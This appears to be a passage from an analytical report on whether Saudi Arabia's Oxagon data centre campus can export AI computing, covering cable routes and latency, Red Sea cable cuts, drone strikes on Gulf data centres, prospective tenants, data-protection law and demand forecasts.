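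Counting landing sites can inflate a cable count, because a single cable with four landings adds four to the total. MEED's *Soaring data demand drives boom* forecast 27 Saudi landing sites once 2Africa arrived. The Saudi Vision Cable, built by the national telecoms company stc, has four landings along 1,160 km of the Red Sea, all in Saudi Arabia. Capacity, a telecoms magazine, classes it as domestic, so a count of export routes should leave it out. For comparison, TeleGeography's *Submarine Cable Map 2026* (2026) lists about two dozen systems for Egypt and more than 40 for Singapore, including some under construction.

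Cable capacity should not limit an exporter of AI text. Oxagon's first 100 MW would power about 50,000 GPUs at 2 kW each. If each GPU produced 2,000 tokens a second (an assumed rate), the building would send out 100 million tokens a second, or 3.2 gigabits per second at four bytes per token. Software adds addresses and formatting to each fragment of an answer, but even if this made the traffic 50 times larger, the total would be 160 gigabits per second. *Asia can't afford a 'cloudless' day* (Jain, 2026), an article by a network executive at Tata Communications, describes a single connection of 400 gigabits per second as the current baseline for AI work. The Africa-1 cable alone has a design capacity of 96 terabits per second, 600 times what the building would need. Video and large backups use far more capacity than text.

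An exporter of computing power needs cables that don't all fail together. *The Global Submarine Cable Network* (Mauldin, 2025), a set of slides from October 2025, lists seven landing stations in Jeddah with a total of 14 cable connections. Several companies own the stations, which protects against one operator's mistake or a fire in one building, but much less against a threat to the whole city or to the sea outside it. The cables converge again further north, and more than 90% of the data traffic between Europe and Asia passes through Egypt, according to research cited by Hancock (2026) in *The Gulf’s AI boom is driving the race to control the data*. A route that avoids both Jeddah and Egypt would add more protection than several extra cables through them.

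One of the existing cables may also be unattractive to American tenants. TeleGeography's *PEACE Cable* describes a system, supplied by the Chinese company HMN Tech, that has linked Jeddah with Marseille, Mombasa and Singapore since 2022. The American ban on Chinese equipment applies inside HUMAIN's data centres, but a tenant under that much scrutiny may prefer another cable.

### How data would reach Oxagon

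The nearest landing point to Oxagon is Duba, a port town on the same stretch of coast. The Africa-1 cable came ashore there in February 2025 and was due to be fully working by early 2026, according to Capacity's *Mobily lands Africa-1 subsea cable in Saudi Arabia, boosting regional connectivity* (2025). It runs 10,000 km from Pakistan to France, according to Developing Telecoms' *Mobily lands Africa-1 subsea cable in Saudi Arabia*. Mauldin still listed it as on hold in March, so it missed its planned opening date.

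It is unclear whether 2Africa will also serve Duba. MEED and Middle East Eye both expected it to, but Digitalisation World's *center3 rolls out 800G Submarine Network with Ciena* mentions only Jeddah and Yanbu. center3 is the stc subsidiary that co-owns the cable.

Until one of these opens, Oxagon's obvious link to the world is the domestic Saudi Vision Cable, which connects Duba with Jeddah's international stations about 750 km to the south. Data for Europe would travel down the coast to Jeddah and back up again, adding some 1,500 km each way, or 15 milliseconds to a round trip. The delay is minor, but dependence on Jeddah is a bigger problem because it removes much of the benefit of building so far from the crowded part of the network.

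Oxagon's connections should improve. Google's Blue-Raman system will eventually connect Italy to India through Saudi Arabia, avoiding the Suez corridor, according to Capacity. The Saudi operator Salam also plans to link the Red Sea to Medusa, a new Mediterranean cable with a design capacity of 480 terabits, according to Developing Telecoms' *Etihad Salam and AFR-IX to connect Medusa cable to the Red Sea*. Both projects would help most with traffic to Europe, where Saudi connections are already strongest.

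### Half the world within 120 milliseconds

Nanda's half of the world consists of 1.4 billion people in Africa, 2 billion in South and Southeast Asia, 450 million in Europe and another 350 million reached through Europe towards the United States. These add up to 4.2 billion, which is indeed about half of humanity. To test the claim, one needs only the speed of light in glass fibre, about 200 km per millisecond:

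Longest possible cable = 200 km per ms × 120 ms ÷ 2 = 12,000 km

The division by two accounts for the request travelling out and the reply travelling back. If Nanda meant 120 milliseconds one way, the limit would be 24,000 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so that limit would cover most of the world and the claim would be far too modest. Al-Eqtisadiah also uses the Arabic for "response time", so Nanda almost certainly meant the round trip.

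The table shows estimated delays from Oxagon to six cities. The cable lengths are approximate and follow the usual sea routes. The last column adds an assumed 20% for network equipment and detours.

| City | Cable route from Oxagon | Minimum round trip | With 20% added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | 5,000 km | 50 ms | 60 ms |
| Mumbai | 5,500 km | 55 ms | 66 ms |
| Nairobi | 6,000 km | 60 ms | 72 ms |
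| Singapore | 9,500 km | 95 ms | 114 ms |
| New York | 11,500 km | 115 ms | 138 ms |
| Lagos | 12,500 km | 125 ms | 150 ms |

The claim fails for the United States. New York would be just within the limit if the fibre were the only source of delay, but most Americans live further west, and Los Angeles is at least another 40 milliseconds away. The claim also fails for Lagos, which is only about 4,200 km from Jeddah in a straight line but three times as far by the usual cable route through the Mediterranean and down the Atlantic coast.

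Taking out the Americans and about 450 million West Africans leaves 3.4 billion people. But Nanda undercounts South and Southeast Asia by some 700 million and omits Saudi Arabia's neighbours in the Middle East, who number about 300 million. Correcting both brings the total back above 4 billion, even if the Philippines and other distant places are excluded. The claim of about half the world therefore holds for a round trip on good cables, though for a somewhat different set of people. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly places over half of the world's internet users, the people who could actually be customers, in the Indian Ocean region.

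Traffic does not always take the most direct cables. Mauldin warns that a cable map shows which places are connected, not how much capacity operators have put on each connection, and that 84% of the Middle East's used international capacity goes to Europe. Europeans make up only 11% of Nanda's 4.2 billion people. If an Indian network exchanges traffic with Saudi networks in Marseille, a request from Mumbai to Oxagon passes Oxagon on its way to France and then has to come back. That route is about 13,000 km in each direction, so the round trip takes at least 130 milliseconds. Saudi operators could fix this by buying more capacity to Asia and Africa and persuading networks there to connect directly. The Internet Society's *Saudi Arabia*, a country profile, rates the kingdom's international connections "very good" but competition in its market "poor", and weak competition tends to keep the price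 of such capacity high.

A data centre in Mumbai could reach most of the same people within 120 milliseconds, as well as much of China, so Saudi Arabia's position is not unique.

### Which AI work needs a quick reply

Training tolerates delay because its GPUs exchange results within one building. The large datasets it needs can also be sent overseas fairly quickly. A petabyte (a million gigabytes) would take about 22 hours over a 100-gigabit connection. Delay doesn't matter for batch jobs either, such as summarizing a million documents overnight.

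For a chatbot, the user's wait is roughly:

Wait = (round trips × network delay) + time to the first token + (tokens in the answer ÷ tokens per second)

Suppose a model takes half a second to begin and then writes 400 tokens at 80 a second. The answer is complete after 5.5 seconds, and a network delay of 120 milliseconds adds about 2%. Opening a new secure connection typically takes two extra round trips, which raises the total network delay to 360 milliseconds, under 7% of the wait. Models that reason before they answer can take minutes, which makes the network delay negligible.

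Delay matters more for voice assistants. People in conversation usually leave a gap of only about a fifth of a second between turns, so users can hear the difference when an assistant takes 0.62 seconds to reply instead of 0.5. A company that has worked hard to cut a tenth of a second from its software's response time is unlikely to accept that delay again for slightly cheaper electricity. Suggestions that appear while a programmer types are also sensitive to delay.

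Network delay could slow AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps using other software, by a little or a lot, depending on how long each step takes. If an agent's model runs at Oxagon while its files sit near New York, 138 milliseconds away, the network adds 28 seconds over 200 steps. If the model takes five seconds per step, the job takes nearly 17 minutes without the delay, which adds less than 3%. If each step takes 0.2 seconds, the delay adds 69%. The customer could avoid this by moving the files to Saudi Arabia, but would then depend on the kingdom for storage as well as computing.

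Some machines, such as connected devices and self-driving vehicles, need their computing much closer, a Gulf cable operator told Computer Weekly. A car at 100 km/h travels more than three metres in 120 milliseconds, so a data centre in the same or a neighbouring country would serve these machines. That business would add little to exports.

Most inference, which Nanda expects to be Oxagon's main business, can tolerate enough delay to be done in Saudi Arabia for customers thousands of kilometres away. Those customers can also use data centres in Norway or Texas. A Berlin firm willing to send its documents to Oxagon will choose on price, chips and trust rather than distance. Geography gives Saudi Arabia an advantage only where 50 milliseconds matters and there is no closer data centre, as with voice assistants in parts of East Africa. That market may grow, but it is far smaller than half the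 world.

### Cut cables in the Red Sea

Sea cables from Jeddah or Oxagon to India and East Africa pass through the Bab al-Mandab, the narrow strait between Yemen and Djibouti. In February 2024 the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, hit a cargo ship near the strait with a missile. The crew dropped anchor and abandoned the ship. It then drifted, dragging its anchor for about 70 km and breaking three cables. Repairs took almost four months according to Mauldin's 2025 account and six months according to the 2026 account.

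The next failure, in September 2025, damaged four cables. Engineers needed five months to repair three of them, and the fourth was still out of service in March 2026. Jain recalls that networks sent traffic over longer routes, which slowed cloud services across Asia and the Middle East and raised costs for businesses that depend on quick responses.

Broken cables are routine outside the Red Sea. Operators repair about 200 faults a year worldwide, mostly caused by anchors and fishing, and keep ships ready for the work. But a repair ship needs a permit to enter a country's waters and has to sit still over the fault, which makes it an easy target. Mauldin found that insurers were reluctant to cover either installation or repair in the Red Sea. This is the main reason to worry about the seven extra cables in Nanda's forecast, because ships can't lay them without insurance.

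An AI exporter would cope better with a cable cut than a video service would, because text takes up so little capacity, but its responses would be delayed. If every cable in the strait failed and the land routes across Arabia were full, traffic from Oxagon to Mumbai might have to go through Europe and around Africa, a distance of 25,000 km or more. The round trip would then take at least 250 milliseconds, a delay that people using a voice assistant would notice but people using a chatbot barely would.

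Repeated cuts could do more harm by deterring the companies that pay for cables. Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and other content companies accounted for 74% of international bandwidth use in 2024, and Mauldin notes that new cables are increasingly hard to finance without the largest of them. Houthi attacks have stopped Google and Meta from building cables in the Red Sea since 2024, according to Hancock. Aziz Aluthman Fakhroo, head of the Qatari telecoms group Ooredoo, told Hancock that data flows grow by about 30% a year while nobody has added capacity for five to seven years. His claim about capacity is overstated, since the PEACE cable opened in 2022, but traffic growing at 30% a year doubles in under three years.

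### The war and Amazon's data centres

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a military campaign against Iran. The next day Iran launched drones at American data centres in the Gulf. Drones hit two sites of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, in the United Arab Emirates, and another exploded near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. According to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026), AWS reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting. Hancock notes that these were the first military attacks to disrupt the data centres of a large American technology company.

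AWS divides each cloud region into "availability zones", separate sites that can take over from each other after a fire or a power failure. The strikes disabled two of the UAE region's three zones at once, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Customers who had followed the standard advice to spread their systems over several zones still went offline. AWS told them to restore from backups elsewhere and move their work out of the Middle East.

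A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, taking the whole region offline. At the end of that month, AWS was still not charging customers in either country, and repairs would probably take months more, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, though most customers had already moved. By then the outage had lasted about 198 days, whereas DataVolt's availability promise in Tashkent allows about 95 minutes of downtime a year.

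These attacks on sites in other countries matter to Saudi Arabia because HUMAIN expects AWS to install up to 150,000 GPUs in Riyadh. Other American companies are also hesitating in the region. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of a 5 GW complex in Abu Dhabi but had not signed a lease by mid-September, according to the Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). The article does not establish that the war is the reason.

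HUMAIN told Bloomberg in early September that the war had not delayed its plan to reach 1.9 GW of AI capacity by 2030. This is only partly reassuring, because a company can be on schedule for 2030 without having built much by 2026. HUMAIN and DataVolt announced the ground-breaking at Oxagon on 31 August, and Nebius signed its preliminary agreement in October, when the risk was obvious. These steps are better evidence that the war hasn't deterred everyone, although a preliminary agreement leaves Nebius time to see how the conflict develops.

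Fakhroo argues that local demand is strong enough to keep data centres in the region growing. Governments and banks want their data inside the country, so they will rebuild after an attack. That is a good argument for a data centre in Qatar that serves Qataris, but it doesn't support Nanda's forecast, because a foreign customer who came to Saudi Arabia for cheap computing can leave as easily as AWS's customers did.

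### How exposed Oxagon is

Amazon's damaged sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain are roughly 200 to 250 km from the Iranian coast, while Oxagon is about 1,300 km from the nearest part of Iran. An attack drone flying at 180 km/h would take about seven hours to reach Oxagon, compared with a little over one hour to reach the Amazon sites, which gives air defences much longer to find it. A ballistic missile would still reach Oxagon in around ten minutes.

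Oxagon's location on the Red Sea also means that servers and transformers can arrive through the Suez Canal without passing through the Strait of Hormuz, the entrance to the Gulf. Mauldin notes that most of Saudi Arabia's international bandwidth also lands on the Red Sea, so fighting in the Gulf threatens only a small part of it. Only one of the regional cable repair company's five ships was on hand in the Gulf in March.

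But the western coast is closer to the Houthis' targets. The Houthis have repeatedly fired drones and missiles at Eilat, an Israeli port less than 200 km north of Oxagon, so they can reach the campus. In 2022 they set fire to an oil depot in Jeddah. Oxagon therefore faces less danger from Iran than a site in Abu Dhabi does, but more from the Houthis, Iran's ally in Yemen, whose behaviour depends on a separate conflict. A 1.5 GW campus would also hold about $48 billion of its tenants' machines, making it an attractive target for anyone who wants to hurt both Saudi Arabia and the United States.

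Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war, so owners have to buy separate cover or bear the risk themselves. The first 100 MW at Oxagon would need a building worth about $1 billion and, by the earlier cost model, $3.2 billion of machines. Assuming war cover cost 1% of their combined value a year, the premium would be $42 million. Paying two cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity instead of six would save about $46 million a year. A modest war premium could therefore cancel nearly all the savings from cheap power. The tenants, who own the machines, would pay about three-quarters of the premium.

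Lenders would consider whether DataVolt could keep repaying them after an attack. If an attack closed the first building for six months and the tenants stopped paying rent, DataVolt would need about $40 million from reserves or insurance just to cover the loan payments estimated earlier.

### Overland cables and backup sites

Gulf companies are now paying for several ways around the dangerous waters, which Hancock describes:

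| Project | Route | Announced cost | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| SONIC | Jeddah to Muscat through Riyadh, over land | Not given | Due about February 2027 |
| SilkLink | Across Syria to the Mediterranean, with links to Jordan, Lebanon and Turkey | $800 million | First phase to start between August 2027 and February 2028 |
| Fibre in the Gulf | By sea from Oman to Iraq, then through Turkey | Over $500 million | Late 2027, but the war has disrupted work |
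| WorldLink | UAE to Iraq by sea, then to Turkey | $700 million | In phases over five years |

SONIC looks the most useful to Oxagon. It would let data for India cross Saudi Arabia and enter the sea in Oman, beyond both the Bab al-Mandab and the Strait of Hormuz. This route from Oxagon to Mumbai is about 4,500 km, compared with 5,500 km by sea, so it would be faster as well as safer. It crosses only Saudi Arabia and Oman, so it doesn't depend on politics in Syria or Iraq.

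The northern routes are less certain. SilkLink depends on lasting peace in Syria, and Ooredoo cannot get cable-laying ships into the Gulf for its own project. Mauldin cautions that fighting can damage land networks too, and that they may not have enough capacity to replace the sea cables. They should have enough to carry AI text.

Customers need a second site because cables are no use if the data centre itself is destroyed. This is easier for AI companies than for banks. A finished model is a file of perhaps a terabyte, which takes under two minutes to copy over a 100-gigabit connection, and companies can save a training run's progress abroad every few hours. They could then restore almost everything they lost in an attack.

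Replacing the GPUs is harder, because idle ones cost as much as busy ones. A customer that keeps one spare megawatt in another country for every ten in Saudi Arabia adds about 10% to its costs, more than the 6% that two-cent power saves in the earlier model. If it lost all ten, the spare would replace only a tenth of them. A hyperscaler can replace lost capacity at lower cost by shifting work to data centres it already runs elsewhere and delaying less urgent jobs. HUMAIN could spread its machines between Oxagon and Riyadh, which are far enough apart that a single strike wouldn't hit both, although a war could. The UAE is considering putting data centres underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. That would protect the machines from drones, but the buildings would cost more, and the substations and cooling equipment outside would still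 need defending.

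## Who would buy the computing power and under whose law

Foreign companies have announced plans for about 1.25 GW of computing in Saudi Arabia, which would nearly fill Oxagon. Most of these plans are preliminary, and two-thirds of the capacity is for companies with Saudi state-backed shareholders. Foreign customers would also place their data under Saudi law. European privacy rules make that difficult, so the kingdom has proposed letting foreign law apply inside some of its data centres.

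### Nebius at Oxagon

Nebius is the only customer DataVolt has named for Oxagon, and it may take up to half of the first 100 MW. The companies call their October document a "preliminary framework agreement", according to TradeArabia's *Humain, DataVolt join forces with Nebius for giga AI campus in NEOM* (2026). Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* calls Nebius the "anchor customer", a large early tenant that helps attract others. ServerNews' *Nebius арендует до 50 МВт в дата-центре в городе будущего Неом* (2026) reports that DataVolt described its talks with Nebius as advanced.

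Nebius has made firmer commitments elsewhere. Three weeks earlier it had signed a binding agreement for the same capacity, 50 MW, in the United States, according to dpa-AFX's *Nebius Signs 50 MW Deal With AIB Data Centers* (2026). At the end of November it signed a seven-year contract for 134 MW with the Israeli developer Mega Or, bringing its total with Mega Or to 222 MW, according to CFi.CN's *Nebius获134MW数据中心新协议 AI算力增长获保障* (2026). The 134 MW is due in the second quarter of 2028, later than the first part of Oxagon, so an early stage of construction doesn't explain why the Saudi agreement is only preliminary. The risk of war probably doesn't explain it either, if the new sites are in Israel like Mega Or's other data centres.

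Oxagon would also be a small part of Nebius's business. ServerNews lists existing or planned sites in Finland, Britain, France, Iceland, Israel and the United States, including a 240 MW campus that Nebius is building in northern France and a gigawatt project in Pennsylvania. Nebius has plenty of demand, and CFi.CN reports that customers' advance payments will cover all the capital spending on its new contracts. CFi.CN also reports that delays in installing equipment forced Nebius to cut its 2026 revenue forecast to $3.1 billion. If the delays continue, Nebius could easily drop a site it has not yet committed to.

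### HUMAIN's foreign customers

The table lists the foreign customers whose planned capacity is known or can be estimated, starting with the firmest agreement. HUMAIN is a party to all the agreements.

| Customer | Planned capacity | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Luma AI | 100 MW | Reported contract, November 2025 |
| Nebius | Up to 50 MW | Preliminary framework, October 2026 |
| xAI | 500 MW | Framework agreement, November 2025 |
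| Together AI | 250 MW | Partnership, August 2026 |
| Unnamed American customer | 50 MW | Announcement, October 2026 |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Up to 150,000 chips, about 300 MW | Announced plan, November 2025 |

The unnamed customer may be one of the others, in which case the total of 1.25 GW counts 50 MW twice.

Luma AI, an American company that makes video-generating models, is the first customer of HUMAIN's joint venture with AMD and Cisco. The American Bazaar describes Luma as supplying the computing for the venture's first 100 MW, but Luma must be the buyer, because it needs computing to run its models. The venture had its first machines running by August 2026, so Luma may already be using some of them.

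Elon Musk's xAI has the largest plan, but its need for Saudi capacity has become less clear. Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN* describes the deal as a framework agreement that also covered the use of xAI's Grok models across Saudi Arabia. Some of the computing could therefore serve Saudis. *Elon Musk Announces xAI, Humain, Nvidia Partnership To Launch 500MW Project* (Gill, 2025) reports a first stage of only 50 MW. The 18,000 chips HUMAIN has set aside for xAI would draw nearly that much, about 47 MW including cooling.

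SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has since taken over xAI and plans about 13 GW of data centres in 2027, with 3.6 GW already under construction, according to *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026). The Saudi site would add less than 4% to the planned 13 GW. SpaceX also rents computing power to others, so HUMAIN's largest prospective customer is now a competitor. The AI developer Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). This is strong evidence of demand, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Three years of payments would total about $45 billion, of which SpaceX can count on only about $3.75 billion at any time. Even a signed contract may therefore give a lender little security.

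Together AI, an American AI cloud company, may be more of a sales agent than a tenant. In a joint press release, Together AI and HUMAIN announced a new 250 MW data centre in Saudi Arabia for developers and businesses worldwide. HUMAIN contributes infrastructure and capital, and Together AI contributes its software and customers. The companies did not mention any commitment by Together AI to pay for capacity it can't sell. If there is none, HUMAIN bears the risk of idle machines.

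The partners expect over $5 billion in "gross annualized revenue" in the first year. That is $20 million per megawatt, more than two and a half times the yearly cost in the earlier model. At 2 kW per chip, they would have to earn about $4.60 per hour from each of 125,000 GPUs, every hour of the year. Companies usually annualize revenue by scaling up a shorter period's figure to a full year, so actual receipts in the first year could be much lower.

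The AWS project was only a plan when HUMAIN announced it, and the plan predates the Iranian attacks on AWS's sites in the Gulf. The 150,000 chips would include AWS's own Trainium processors as well as Nvidia's and would serve customers worldwide, according to Channel Post MEA's *AWS and HUMAIN Expand Partnership with NVIDIA AI Infrastructure*.

HUMAIN has other well-known partners, but they add little measurable export demand. MEA Tech Watch's *Humain Secures 211 Land Plots in Saudi Arabia for Gigawatt-Scale AI Expansion* (2026) names the software company Adobe as an early customer. Microsoft plans to offer HUMAIN's Arabic model, Allam, through its own products, according to *Microsoft and HUMAIN announce long-term strategic collaboration to enable AI transformation* (2026). This could export Saudi software without using a Saudi data centre. The French developer Mistral (2026) is working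 with HUMAIN to serve Saudi Arabia and the Middle East, so only services to users outside Saudi Arabia could count as exports.

HUMAIN's existing Nvidia cloud mainly serves Saudi government bodies and companies, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA AI cloud*. The Ministry of Commerce, for example, uses it to detect fraud and register businesses. HUMAIN says the cloud is more than 90% utilised and plans to expand it to about 35 MW by mid-2027. But in 2025 Tareq Amin said that HUMAIN had sold all its existing and unfinished capacity and that only about 1% of the customers were in Saudi Arabia, according to Particle.news' *Saudi AI Firm Humain Says Capacity Is Sold Out*. Both accounts of HUMAIN's customers can be true if most of the foreign sales were for unfinished data centres, in which case most of the computing power sold abroad would not be delivered until those sites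 open.

### When a sale counts as an export

Nanda's plan to sell all of the Oxagon campus's capacity abroad doesn't quite match the joint announcement with HUMAIN. MEED's report of the announcement describes a data centre for domestic and international customers. NEOM's version doesn't include that phrase, but it quotes Nanda on bringing "world class digital infrastructure capacity to the Kingdom". HUMAIN could also use some of the 100 MW it is developing with DataVolt to expand its domestic cloud, which is nearly full.

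Saudi demand could absorb a lot of capacity. Hancock cites official figures of 467 MW of data centres in early 2026, well above Nanda's 300 MW. Hancock also cites an Alvarez & Marsal estimate that this is 12 watts per person, compared with about 50 in the United States and the UAE. Reaching 50 watts would take roughly 1.9 GW, as much as HUMAIN plans to build by 2030. The kingdom could therefore build everything it has promised for 2030 and export very little.

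Even if Oxagon's tenants are all foreign, trade statistics may not match what Nanda means by exports. Statisticians record an export when a resident of one country sells to a resident of another, wherever the final user is. Using the prices in the earlier example, suppose Nebius's Dutch parent rents space at Oxagon for $20 and sells GPU time to a shop in Jeddah for $100. Saudi Arabia would then export $20 of space and import $100 of computing, even though the machines and the user are both in the kingdom.

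The result changes if Nebius rents the space through a Saudi subsidiary, which Greenberg Traurig says foreign investors in Saudi data centres typically do. The $20 then passes between two Saudi companies and is not an export. If the subsidiary sells the GPU time to a firm in Nairobi, the full $100 is an export. The same building could therefore produce very different export figures depending on how the tenant structures its companies.

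Where the users are is a fairer test of Nanda's claim, but DataVolt, as the landlord, would have to get that information from its tenants. The new American rule on remote access already gives DataVolt a reason to ask its tenants who their customers are.

### Investing in the customers

HUMAIN creates some of its own demand by investing in its customers, and its planned venture fund will require the companies it backs to use Saudi computing or create jobs in the country. Soliman, who wrote in favour of chip exports to the Gulf, described this to Hancock as "industrial policy in a venture wrapper". HUMAIN buys shares as a venture capital fund would, but its investments also serve the government's aim of bringing computing work, and then whole companies, to Saudi Arabia.

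Suppose HUMAIN buys $500 million of shares in an American start-up, which agrees to spend $300 million of the money on GPU time in Riyadh. HUMAIN receives $300 million in revenue, and Saudi Arabia records the same amount in exports. But the money came from HUMAIN, which also has to pay for the chips and electricity. Its profit depends largely on the shares, which could become very valuable or worthless.

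Three of the customers in the table have Saudi state-backed investors. HUMAIN led a $900 million funding round for Luma in November 2025 and put $3 billion into xAI early in 2026. Aramco Ventures led Together AI's $800 million round in July, the month before the data-centre deal, according to Middle East AI News. The three account for 850 MW of the 1.25 GW.

The companies might have come even without the money. Together AI's chief executive, Vipul Prakash, said another reason for going abroad is that local opposition is blocking data centres in the United States. Gizmodo's *Fleeing Data Center Backlash at Home, American AI Startup Sets Up Shop* cites a Gallup poll in which 48% of Americans strongly opposed a new data centre in their area and 7% strongly favoured one. The $800 million is also small beside the $10.8 billion that 250 MW of buildings and machines would cost in the earlier model.

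Saudi Arabia has used the same method to sell oil. In 2023 Aramco bought 10% of the Chinese refiner Rongsheng for about $3.4 billion and agreed to supply 480,000 barrels of crude a day to a refinery that Rongsheng controls. But that refinery has to buy crude from some supplier, and Aramco could sell the same barrels to many other buyers at a known price. HUMAIN has yet to show that it could do the same with its GPU hours. A long contract with a customer that has taken no Saudi money would be better evidence of independent demand, and Nebius is the closest to providing one at Oxagon.

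### Sending European data to Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law covers any processing of personal data inside the kingdom, including data about foreigners. It also lets public bodies obtain the data for security purposes. A foreign customer has to accept this and also comply with the law of its own country.

The European Union has the strictest major rules. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. Companies may send such data freely to countries whose protection the European Commission considers adequate, such as Japan and Switzerland. Saudi Arabia is not one of them. To send data to other countries, companies usually rely on standard contract clauses in which the recipient promises to protect it. Since the EU's highest court ruled in *Schrems II* in 2020, they must also check whether local authorities could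 override those promises. If so, the company must add effective safeguards or not send the data.

Encryption is the usual safeguard, but it works much better for storage than for AI. A Berlin clinic could store encrypted patient records in Saudi Arabia and keep the key in Germany. But if it wanted a model at Oxagon to summarize the records, the GPU would have to work on readable text. In their guidance on *Schrems II*, European regulators found no technical safeguard that would work when a cloud provider needs readable data and the local authorities have excessive powers. Newer Nvidia chips offer "confidential computing", which keeps data encrypted until it is inside the processor. This makes the data much harder for the data centre's staff to read, but the clinic would still have to convince a regulator that the protection was enough.

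In May 2025 Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could view European users' data and TikTok had not shown that the data was adequately protected from Chinese law. A European company using Oxagon would similarly have to assess whether personal data it sent there was adequately protected from Saudi law.

These rules affect Nebius directly because it is based in the Netherlands, and the GDPR applies to companies in the EU that process data for others, even if the customer is in India. Nebius could keep sensitive European work in Finland or France and use Oxagon for everything else, but Saudi Arabia would then lose some of the best-paid work in one of its nearest rich markets.

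A Saudi exporter could build a large business without European hospitals or Indian banks, but it would have to sort its customers by the law that applies to each. Some work, such as weather simulation and chip design, involves little or no personal data. The United States has no general ban on sending personal data to Saudi Arabia. India's 2023 privacy law allows transfers unless the government restricts a particular country, although India's central bank requires companies to store payment data in India.

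### Data embassies

In April 2025 the Saudi communications regulator, CST, published a draft Global AI Hub Law for public comment. It would create "data embassies", data centres on Saudi soil where foreign law governs the data. Estonia has had one in Luxembourg since 2017, under a treaty that protects its servers much as diplomatic law protects an embassy. The Saudi draft extends the idea to private companies, with three kinds of hub:

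| Type | Who would run it | How foreign law would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Private hub | A foreign government, for its own data | By agreement between the two governments |
| Extended hub | A company working with a foreign government | By agreement between the two governments, and between the foreign government and the company |
| Virtual hub | A service provider, for its customers | Saudi authorities approve the foreign country whose law applies |

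Virtual hubs would matter most for exports, because an AI cloud could use one without a treaty. A court in the customer's country could issue orders about the data, and Saudi courts would help enforce them.

In January 2026, nine months after the draft law appeared, Greenberg Traurig still listed jurisdiction, applicable law and access rights as open questions for foreign public-sector data held in the kingdom. This suggests the law was not yet in force. A customer signing a contract in late 2026 would need to confirm that the law had since passed and that the customer's country was on the approved list.

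Even if the law took effect, it would not remove the GDPR problem. The data would still leave the European Union, so a company would have to assess what the Saudi authorities could do in practice. A virtual hub could help with that assessment if Saudi courts had a record of respecting foreign law, which would take years to build. The government could also repeal or override its own law. Breaking a treaty would have worse consequences for it, so the two kinds of hub that require a treaty offer stronger protection, but they suit governments better than software firms.

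American export controls would complicate this further, because a hub under German law would still contain American chips, and the US government would want to know who uses them.

Bahrain tried a similar approach in 2018, with a law that lets foreign cloud customers keep their data under their home country's law. AWS opened a cloud region there the next year, but Bahrain remains a small market. The law also offered no remedy to customers who lost data in Iranian drone attacks in 2026.

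### Surveillance and state access

Human rights groups worry that the Saudi state could use data centres to identify its critics. In 2021 Human Rights Watch and dozens of other organisations asked Google to halt its plans for a cloud region in the kingdom, citing the government's record of spying on dissidents and imprisoning people for what they wrote online. In 2023 a Saudi court sentenced a retired teacher, Mohammed al-Ghamdi, to death over posts on X and YouTube. An appeals court overturned the sentence the following year, and he then received 30 years in prison.

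The most relevant case for a data centre is that of two former Twitter employees, whom American prosecutors charged with using their access to look up Saudi dissidents' accounts for the Saudi government. A jury convicted one in 2022, and the other had left for Saudi Arabia. A data embassy would not prevent this kind of leak, because the information got out through people with legitimate access, not through a legal order.

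How exposed a customer is depends on what it buys. At Oxagon, a colocation tenant such as Nebius would control its own servers and encryption keys, so the data center's staff could unplug a machine but not easily read the data on it. A customer that buys tokens from HUMAIN sends its prompts to a company owned by a sovereign wealth fund that the crown prince chairs. The state would then be both the supplier and the authority that might ask for the customer's data.

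Saudi officials deny that the kingdom holds political prisoners. When Fox News asked Mohammed bin Salman in 2023 about al-Ghamdi's death sentence, he said he was ashamed of it, blamed bad laws and promised to change them. The kingdom's more practical answer to foreign customers is its privacy law and its draft law on data embassies. Because customers mainly fear the state that wrote these laws, the laws would be more convincing if an independent court could rule against the security services.

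These concerns have not kept the largest companies out. Google opened its Saudi cloud region in November 2023, and Microsoft and AWS have made agreements with HUMAIN. But a company can open a data centre for Saudi customers without sending anyone else's data there, so these decisions are weak evidence of whether foreign customers would send theirs. For a bank or a news organisation, the harm from one leak could far outweigh a saving of a few percent on computing.

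### Demand until 2036

Nanda answers doubts about customers by predicting a ten-year shortage of computing power. He told Martin that he sees no bubble in data centres and chips, and that any AI bubble is in the valuations of start-ups building new applications. But start-ups rent GPUs with their investors' money, so if their valuations collapsed, some of DataVolt's tenants would lose customers.

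Independent forecasts support strong growth in demand, but they don't establish how long a shortage would last. The consulting firm McKinsey estimates that demand for AI data centres could reach 156 GW by 2030, according to a company announcement carried by the news agency AAP. HUMAIN's 1.9 GW would be just over 1% of that, so Saudi Arabia doesn't need an exceptional boom to fill its data centres. But McKinsey's scenarios, published in 2025, ranged from 78 to 205 GW of additional AI capacity between 2025 and 2030.

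The International Energy Agency's 2025 forecast covers more of Nanda's period. The agency expected data centres worldwide to increase their electricity use from 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to about 945 in 2030 and 1,200 in 2035. Growth would slow from about 15% a year before 2030 to 5% a year afterwards, when DataVolt would still be building most of Oxagon. The agency's scenarios for 2035 ranged from 700 to 1,700 terawatt-hours. AI has advanced quickly since the forecast, which makes the higher figures more plausible, but the range is too wide to rule out either a shortage or a glut.

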